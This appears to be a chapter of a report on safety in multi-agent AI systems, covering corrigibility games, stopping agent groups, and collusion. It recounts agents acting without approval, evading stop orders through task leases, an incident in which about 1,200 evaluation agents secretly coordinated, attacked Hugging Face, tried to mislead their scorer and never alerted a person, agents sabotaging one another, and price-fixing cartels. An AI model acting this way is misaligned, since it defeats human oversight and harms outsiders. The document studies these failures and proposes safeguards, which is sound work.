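Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who knows the true value and always chooses correctly will approve the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent waits because only the person knows the true value.

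Real people make mistakes, so the model has them approve an action of value u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues show that it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both 1, the agent waits for approval if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it is confident enough to act without approval, and below it the agent switches itself off. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) also found that agents typically become more likely to ask as their uncertainty grows.

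Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents under one marketing manager, each controlling an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes its own campaign has a mean value of 0.48 and the other's a mean of −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. The table shows the value each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
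|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 does better to wait (0.49) than to act (0.48). Agent 2 also prefers to wait if agent 1 is off, so both are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better to act (0.41) than to wait (0.39). Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better to act (0.10) than to wait (0.03). The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither agent would want to change alone, is for both to launch their campaigns without asking.

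If an agent waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. At the institute, two agents might propose rival corrections to the harbour readings. Each could apply its own at once in case the operations manager chooses the other.

The proof depends on what an agent's action adds once the other agent has acted. If the joint value were simply u₁ + u₂, agent 1's action would add u₁ whatever agent 2 did. Its choice would be the same as if it were alone, and the whole group would wait. With the shared budget, agent 1's action adds

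z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Under agent 1's beliefs, z has a mean of 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The condition for waiting is the same for z as for u, so agent 1 would wait only if the mean were at most 0.32/2 = 0.16. The mean is well above that, so agent 1 acts, because sharing the budget has reduced its uncertainty more than its expected gain.

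Even a small departure from simple addition can have this effect. If running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 behaves as if its mean were 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

An earlier draft of the paper gives an example in which two countries' agents respond to a cyber threat, and whether each should act depends only on what it expects the other to do. Agrawal and colleagues chose the payoffs for illustration. Each agent gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. An agent should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and act if it expects the other to act, so mutual waiting and mutual action are both stable.

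These results show that a group of deferential agents can fail to defer, but not how often real groups do. The model assumes that agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and calculate expected values exactly. Language models may meet none of these conditions. In the advertising example, the agents' means are just inside the limit, and agent 1 gains only 0.02 by not waiting when its partner waits. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with several other ways of combining values, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper.

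They also suggest that communication could help agents agree to wait, or let them mislead each other. They studied only cases with one human overseer, and several people with different aims would probably make the problem harder.

The example does point to a practical safeguard, which is for the platform to make approval a technical requirement. In the model, an agent that acts overrides the manager's kill switch. With this requirement, the agents can only wait or switch off. Once the row and column for acting are removed, waiting is the better choice for both agents in every case, so the manager no longer has to rely on their willingness to defer.

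### Making a stop hold

A large group of agents may not stop completely even when each agent is very likely to obey an order to stop. Suppose each agent obeys 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all eight of the institute's agents obey is then 0.99⁸, or 92 percent. With 100 agents, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and on average one agent keeps working. For all 100 agents to stop 99 percent of the time, each would have to obey about 99.99 percent of the time.

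If 100 agents share a model that obeys orders to stop 99 percent of the time, and they all respond to each order in the same way, none of them will stop in the remaining 1 percent of cases.

The platform should therefore stop the agents itself, by ending their programs or withdrawing their permissions. An agent may not even see an order in time. As Hildebrandt points out, it works from a snapshot of the conversation and can't notice new messages while it is writing, unless the software interrupts it. The platform can cancel the agent's current step and refuse its next attempt to use a tool.

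Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop its work. Suppose agent 3 is subtracting 12 centimetres from the harbour readings under a five-minute lease:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The head of Measurements orders agent 3 to stop. It stops at once. |
| 14:04 | Agent 3 is no longer renewing its lease, so the lease lapses and the task reopens. |
| 14:06 | Agent 5 claims the task and continues from agent 3's last saved version. |

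Both agents followed their instructions, and the work that the head of Measurements tried to stop is continuing. The lease system treated agent 3 as if it had crashed.

To prevent this, the stop has to apply to the task. The platform should mark the task as stopped, cancel the lease, refuse new claims and reject anything an agent tries to save under the old lease. It should do the same for any subtasks agent 3 handed out, just as ending a contract in Smith's contract net also ended its subcontracts. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shutdown is a state that no later step can leave. A stopped task should be just as final for the agents, and only people with the right authority should be able to reopen it.

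Sometimes an order has to apply to more than one task. Wednesday's order concerned the harbour gauge, which two agents were using for Modelling under their own tasks. The platform has to block the gauge file for everyone and deal with copies, since an agent may have saved the readings in its private folder or still have them in its history. The store's log shows which agents have read the file, so the platform can pause them and hold back any results that depend on the readings.

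The manager should rehearse stopping the agents before she needs to. She could set up a harmless task with a lease, a subagent and a copied file, order a stop, and check ten minutes later whether anything is still running.

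## When a group does what its principals did not permit

The manager can stop only what she knows about. On the harbour-road job, an agent working for Modelling used Modelling's computing time to run a forecast for Public Advice, though nobody had told it to. This was unsanctioned coordination, cooperation among agents that their principals did not permit. Even when agents have permission to work together, they can produce something that a single agent on the same model would have refused to produce.

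### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with groups on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for the company's model Claude Opus 4.1.

In ten of the tasks, the group was a consultancy that wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each request on conduct for which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent had to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so role-play is a less likely cause of any difference between it and the group.

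A language model scored the proposals from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. The business score covered six qualities, including innovation and cost savings. The ethics score covered eight criteria from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as dignity and freedom from discrimination. The ethics score therefore measures how well a proposal follows Anthropic's rules, which is narrower than whether the proposal is ethical.

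In the other two tasks, a project manager divided the work on a program among coding agents, which approved each other's work. One program recommended 50 news articles and had to attract as many views as possible, but false articles tended to get more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. These tasks needed no judge because the researchers ran the programs on new data and measured the views and false articles, or the costs and missed cases.

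The table gives the group's average score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

One of the largest differences came in the case of a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers because it considered this predatory, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. The group proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically, and minimising attention from regulators.

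Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but refusals account for only about 22 percent of the difference between single agents and groups. On the original seven-point scale, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals also rated the single agents' work more ethical, at 0.72 on average compared with 0.38 for the groups'. The model's scores were 0.85 and 0.42, so it somewhat exaggerated the difference. The raters were crowdworkers, so their agreement shows that ordinary readers saw the problem, but not that experts in law or ethics would.

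### Why the groups scored lower on ethics

The transcripts point to two causes. One is that dividing the work left most agents with a narrow job. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that searched the web or projected revenue just did their part. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 groups relied on a language model, almost always without such safeguards. An ethical limit can get lost between agents, just as an instruction not to touch the original files can.

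The other cause is that objections didn't reach the agent that wrote the proposal. Agents that raised concerns got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one news run, a coding agent wrote a plan that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted.

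Shen and colleagues found these causes by reading transcripts, which is weaker evidence than changing one thing and measuring the effect. They tested simple forms of review, which failed to close the gap. They also tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with and without a hierarchy, and found that the structure mattered much less than the share of agents told to ignore ethics.

The results also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but so did the group's business advantage. In the news task, both the single agent and the group became more cautious, and the gap between them stayed the same. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored about as low on ethics as a single GPT-4.1 agent. GPT-5-mini groups often did worse than a single agent at the business goal because they couldn't format their emails properly.

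These tasks deliberately set business goals against ethics. In the two software tasks, no program could fully satisfy both, so a group that pursued the business goal harder was bound to lose ethics points. Groups could therefore have scored differently because they focused more on the goal in their instructions, without having any tendency to do harm. But single agents sometimes kept to a limit that groups gave up. In the sepsis task, when the instructions allowed agents to ignore ethics, single agents still refused to discharge patients whose lives were at risk, while groups were more willing to put cost first.

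Suppose the institute's manager asks a group of agents to cut the cost of maintaining the tide gauges. The agent that compares costs suggests closing the harbour gauge, which is the most expensive. Another agent objects that the town uses it for flood warnings, but the agent writing the report never gets the message. The manager could have the platform attach every objection to the final report, so no agent can leave one out. She should also test the whole group on a few requests it ought to question, because testing one agent wouldn't reveal this failure.

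### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

The agents in that study had permission to work together. But when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, in July 2026, it meant to keep each agent isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into some of its systems, mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score their work, and also tried to mislead the scorer.

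The fullest account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They had to rely on sometimes unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

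The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and this successor became the group's main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

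Control of the group was more spread out than in the sprawling hierarchy that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes. The successor sent only about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent two days later as other agents took over coordinating the attack, so stopping it would probably not have stopped the group.

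The agents also developed rules for things they shared. A file or piece of work could have an "owner", and agents posted HOLD, VETO or STOP to restrain each other. In one case, a file that several agents needed disappeared while its owner, agent B, was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only B was supposed to write there. D looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed. When B returned, it thanked D and resumed control.

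The rules often failed, though. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures could show which agent had sent an order, but no person had authorized any of the agents to issue it.

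Some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent under pressure reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Others, without any pressure, shared discoveries that were no use to their own tasks.

### Why agents joined and nobody told a person

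Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, so small differences between the counts mean little.

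Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent's reasoning ended, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner from an account it had no right to use. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the agent obeyed. So a peer's objection could also prevent an action.

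A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought that reporting the problem wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

If each of the 700 attackers had a 1 percent chance of alerting a person, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1 percent. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1 percent, or the agents' decisions depended heavily on each other or on something they had in common. Adding agents to a platform doesn't make it much more likely that one will raise the alarm if they all run on the same model and face the same situation.

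### Weighing the explanations

Impossible tasks help explain how the trouble began. According to Wijk and colleagues, the designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. The agents that found each other while looking for a way to cheat usually had one of these tasks. But an impossible task doesn't explain why an agent would accept work from a stranger or sacrifice its own run.

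Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its training of subagents played an important part in that. A model that practises working under an orchestrator gets its tasks from another agent, so it may learn to treat a confident message from any agent as an assignment. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agent that decided to "obey collective" fits this explanation well, but the agents' reasons, once classified, fit it less well, because three-quarters of the agents did not mention an assignment when they joined the attack.

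Evidence from other developers' models doesn't settle the question. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, so this behavior could have the same cause or a different one. A better test would be to train one version of a model with subagent tasks and another without them, then give both the same message board.

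Training may also have taught the agents to look for ways around their tasks before they interacted with other agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

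More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. This does not clearly show the influence of peers, because these agents were not typical. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose that 2,000 of 20,000 agents are looking for a way to cheat, and half of them find the board. Only 1 percent of the other 18,000 find it. The board then has 1,000 agents from the first group and 180 from the second. About 85 percent of its members were looking for a way to cheat before they read any messages, compared with 10 percent of all the agents.

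But selection can't account for the timing. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them announced a breakthrough. The agents may already have been willing to cheat, but messages from their peers gave hundreds of them the same target within hours. The explanations fit together fairly well. Impossible tasks and training gave agents a reason to look for a way to cheat, the search brought those agents to one place, and the board turned their separate attempts into a joint project.

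To measure the effect of peers, a developer could randomly assign agents possible or impossible tasks and show half of each group a board full of messages about cheating. If agents with possible tasks cheated much more often when shown the board, peers would be causing cheating as well as directing it. The outside investigators couldn't have run this test on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

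### How easily bad behaviour spreads

Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. Anderson concludes more broadly from the incident that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe, and that one situation can lead many copies of a model to misbehave at once, even if none of them had a harmful goal beforehand. Anderson also expects groups that go wrong to develop more ambitious goals, because an agent with a larger aim has more reason to recruit others.

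The incident supports the second of these best. It is poor evidence that safe agents become unsafe together, since many of the agents were already trying to cheat. The study of consultancies and software teams is better evidence for that, but most of the effect disappeared with a newer model. Anderson calls the evidence about ambition mixed, because the group kept to its modest aim of passing a test. The models also ran with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a group with normal safeguards would do the same.

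Mistaken beliefs spread from one agent to another. The first coordinator told its successor that a strict scorer would check how the agents had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the successor accepted the claim and organised much of the group's work around it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats this as cultural transmission, in which agents adopt ideas from earlier agents.

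It is less clear whether harmful aims spread as readily. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the risk from ideas spreading between agents is currently easy to mitigate, which counts against the more alarming readings of the incident. But Anderson suspects that experiments have trouble reproducing the ideas that would catch on in a large group. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied influence through subliminal associations, which would be harder to filter because no message states the harmful idea.

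Harmful aims can persist once an agent has them. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents instructed to pursue a bad goal carried it into later sessions and acted on it in 58 percent of runs (21 to 85 percent, depending on the model). These agents started with the bad goal, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary agents would pick one up from their peers. But it does give operators a reason to check saved notes before restarting a group that has misbehaved.

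### Signs an operator could notice early

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July, agents used a shared internal service so heavily that it failed. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI paused some evaluations and switched to a new copy of the service two days later, which erased the messages agents had left there. The company approved a restart on 7 July. Many agents still had impossible tasks and a shared place to write, and within about 20 hours of the first new runs, agents were leaving each other messages again.

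*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's own report, points out that agents had probed their environment and communicated more and more often during training. A rising trend like this can be a warning even if each case looks minor. The institute's manager could watch for these signs:

| Sign | What to measure | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps working on a task it considers impossible | Time spent after it first writes that the task can't be done | Let it close the task as impossible, and have a person check |
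| Agents leave messages in unexpected places | New files outside the task folders, and file names that read like messages | Find out who has read them before deleting anything |
| A shared service suddenly gets busier | Requests per agent per hour | Find the cause before restarting the service |
| An agent takes orders from an agent with no authority over it | Work that matches no task on the list | Pause the work and ask the agent's principal |
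| Agents spend one department's allowance on another's work | Computing time by task and department | Block further use until both departments agree |
| An agent stops getting messages after it objects | Messages to it before and after the objection | Read the objection |

None of these signs proves misconduct. An agent may write in an odd place because its instructions were vague, and Modelling may have agreed to lend its computing time. The manager should look for several signs among the same agents, or a sign that spreads from one agent to others. Words such as "HOLD" and "owner" are harmless on a platform that uses them for leases, but they are more suspicious among agents that are supposed to work separately.

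A lack of reports from agents is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing is wrong or that no agent will report a problem. The manager can give every agent a tool for messaging her, tell each agent in its instructions that reporting problems is part of its task, and then run a test. She could use an account with no authority to post an offer of another department's computing time, block any attempt to use that time, and count how many of the eight agents report the post and how many try to accept the offer. If none report it, she can change the instructions and repeat the test with a different offer.

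## Acting for several stakeholders

Modelling's agent broke a limit when it used its department's computing time for Public Advice. Agents can also get into trouble while doing exactly what their principals want, because their principals' wishes can conflict, as those of the three departments do by Thursday.

How the agents can handle this depends on whom they work for. The orchestrator on the harbour-road job is one agent with several principals, since it follows Public Advice on the report and Measurements on the gauge. If each department had its own agent, the departments' disagreement would become a conflict between agents. The residents of the harbour road have a stake in the result but can't instruct any agent.

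### One agent with several principals

Developers train language models mostly on conversations with one user, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out. Chat software usually has only one user role, so when three people write to an agent, it gets their messages as one text with names attached. Yang and colleagues describe the agent's problem as choosing, from the actions that the rules allow, the action a with the highest value of

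Σ wᵢUᵢ(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) measures how well action a serves person i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person's wishes. The rules set whose orders take precedence and who may see what. The operator has to supply the weights and the rules because the agent can't infer them from the messages.

The study tested how well 26 models follow such rules. In one test, people with different levels of authority gave an agent instructions, and it had to carry out only the valid ones. Nearly every model did worse when the instructions conflicted. Accuracy fell from 86 to 62 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 94.2 to 86.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94.2 to 91.2 percent for GLM-5.3.

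Stating the rules more clearly didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues gave four older models a register of everyone's identity and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. Sonnet 4.5 also lost 6.7 points when the person with the most authority had a junior job title, even though its instructions said that authority didn't depend on titles. At the institute, such an agent might obey a department head over the technician she has put in charge of the gauge.

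In another test, agents scheduled a meeting for several people. Their success rate rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser used everyone's calendars to answer for them. The manager could therefore collect the departments' wishes and give the orchestrator one agreed statement, instead of letting the three department heads instruct it separately.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

When each principal has a separate agent, no agent sees all the instructions. Anthropic tested this situation in an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model shared a machine, and each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

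With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent cut off the others' access.
- Withdrawal: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
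- Not settled: the agents were still in conflict when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

These categories describe only how each episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, so the 98 percent figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 agents nearly always behaved peacefully. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

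In many of the truces, the agents undid their sabotage, explained in notes that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to intervene. Asking at the start could have prevented the fight. The agents couldn't all finish their tasks, so the choice of language was up to the people who had set those tasks.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents made that choice themselves by holding a contest for the best-performing version. One agent was working in Rust and looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour that language. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set. This is better than sabotage, but the agents didn't ask their users, and a user may have wanted another language because her staff already knew it.

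An operator can prevent much of this. The agents could fight because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. If each had worked on its own copy and only a person could replace the live version, they would probably have produced three finished programs to choose from. The institute could also tell its agents that an unexpected change may come from another agent with a different task, and that they should report it before undoing it.

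### Agents that bargain for people

Principals can also let their agents negotiate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents consulted nobody while bargaining, though Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in practice. Most participants were satisfied with the results.

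Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. But people rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is balanced. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for sellers' higher asking prices.

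The participants were volunteers trading household goods, so the gap may be a different size in an office. Still, if the departments' agents bargain over computing time, they should all use the same model. The manager should also compare the deals herself, because a department that keeps getting worse deals may not notice.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

A deal can suit everyone who makes it and still hurt others. Anthropic showed this with a pricing game for three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In such a game, called Bertrand competition, buyers favour the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until prices are close to cost.

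When the agents had a private channel, they colluded almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, and 90 buyers each buy one item at the lowest price. If all three charge 11, each sells 30 items and makes a profit of 30. If they all charge 15, each makes 150. The buyers then pay 360 more in total, all of which goes to the sellers.

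The sellers don't need to talk to keep the price at 15. A seller that cuts its price to 14.90 gets all 90 buyers and earns 441 in that round. But if the others see the cut and return to 11 permanently, it earns only 30 in each later round. Undercutting earns the seller 501 over three rounds, compared with 450 for staying at 15, but over four rounds it earns 531, compared with 600. So a seller that looks at least four rounds ahead has a reason to keep its price high if the sellers can see each other's prices.

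In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how patience, access to data and the number of sellers affect prices. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
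| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, but Anthropic reports it in groups of three to eight. The two studies used different models and rules, so an operator can't count on having more agents to prevent collusion.

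Small details of the set-up can also affect prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, an early study of such agents, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions could substantially change how high prices went. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running the agents. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high when they played against each other. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated the probabilities of charging different prices, moved towards competitive prices.

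*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about a simulated market, reports that models from every major developer, not just Claude, formed cartels over an optional chat channel. Training can make this behaviour worse. According to Anderson, Claude began to form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, after Anthropic trained it to resist exploitation by other agents and to run businesses. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson finds the balance hard to strike, because agents that cooperate easily may collude and agents that resist others' influence may fight.

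Suppose the institute's departments bid for computing time through their agents. If all the agents agree to bid very little, the manager can't tell which department needs the time most. She should keep both current and past bids secret.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that societies forbid some kinds of cooperation because they can harm outsiders, such as students sharing answers in an exam. It still predicts that widely shared improvements in cooperation will do more good than harm, because they directly benefit the people who cooperate. That is plausible on average, but a particular group of outsiders could still be harmed.

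The residents of the harbour road could be such a group. Suppose the three departments agree to publish on Friday without mentioning the doubt about the gauge. Each department gains 3 points from ending the argument, and the residents lose 20 because they prepare for the wrong flood risk. An agent that counts only its principals' wishes calculates a gain of 9, but the total including the residents is a loss of 11.

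Somebody therefore has to decide whose interests count before an agent combines people's wishes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises the same question about training, where developers must choose who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The manager could name a staff member to speak for the residents. She could also make a rule that the departments can't bargain away, such as "Every report must state known doubts about its data."

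### Combining competing wishes

An assistance game is a model in which an agent helps a person without fully knowing what that person wants, and has to learn it from the person's behaviour. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend this to an agent that helps N people with different wishes. The agent needs a rule that turns their separate payoffs, R₁ to R_N, into one goal. Two common rules are

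sum = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

worst-off = min(R₁, R₂, …, R_N)

Suppose the institute has two plans for next month's computing time. Plan X gives most of it to Public Advice, and plan Y divides it equally. Each department says how many points each plan is worth to it.

| Plan | Public Advice | Measurements | Modelling | Sum | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

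X has the higher sum, 14 to 12. Y wins under the worst-off rule because the department that does worst gets 4 under Y but only 1 under X. Y also wins a majority vote, since both Measurements and Modelling prefer it.

Adding the points makes sense only if a point means the same to each department. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues get a common scale by assuming that each person's payoffs add up to 1. Here that means dividing Public Advice's points by 14, Measurements' by 7 and Modelling's by 5. Plan X then scores 0.71 + 0.43 + 0.20 = 1.34 and plan Y scores 1.66, so Y now has the higher total, although no department's wishes have changed. The result differs because the new scale gives every department an equal stake, while the original gave Public Advice the largest.

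The sum also depends on honest reports. If Modelling says that Y is worth 8 to it instead of 4, Y's total rises to 16 and Y wins. Any figure above 6 would make Y win, and Modelling gains 3 points by lying. Public Advice could respond by exaggerating the value of X. If every department reports 10 for the plan it prefers and 0 for the other, the sum becomes a majority vote, which Y wins by 20 to 10.

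The worst-off rule is just as easy to manipulate. Public Advice can say that Y is worth nothing to it. The lowest reported value for Y is then 0, compared with 1 for X, so X wins and Public Advice gets 10 instead of 4.

A majority vote between two plans doesn't have this problem, because a department can only hurt itself by voting for the plan it likes less. Nor does it require comparing one department's points with another's. But it ignores how much is at stake, and it can fail with three plans. Suppose the departments rank X, Y and a new plan Z like this:

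- Public Advice: X, Z, Y
- Measurements: Y, X, Z
- Modelling: Z, Y, X

A majority prefers plan Y to plan X, X to Z, and Z to Y, so every plan loses to one of the others. If the orchestrator holds a vote between two plans and then another between the winner and the third, the plan it leaves until last always wins.

This is an example of a general difficulty. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* summarises Arrow's theorem as showing that no voting rule can generally meet several reasonable requirements unless one person decides everything. Developers face a version of this problem when they train models on the judgements of people who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the conditions under which these training methods provably violate such requirements.

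Fickinger and colleagues apply a related theorem, by Allan Gibbard, to agents that learn from several people. If a rule doesn't involve chance, honesty is always everyone's best strategy only if the rule allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Drawing lots to choose which department decides would also keep everyone honest, but the winner could get all the computing time.

### Making false reports costly

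There are some ways around the theorem. One is to make each department pay for the loss its report causes the others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes this family of rules, called Groves mechanisms, which work if people can put a monetary value on what they want.

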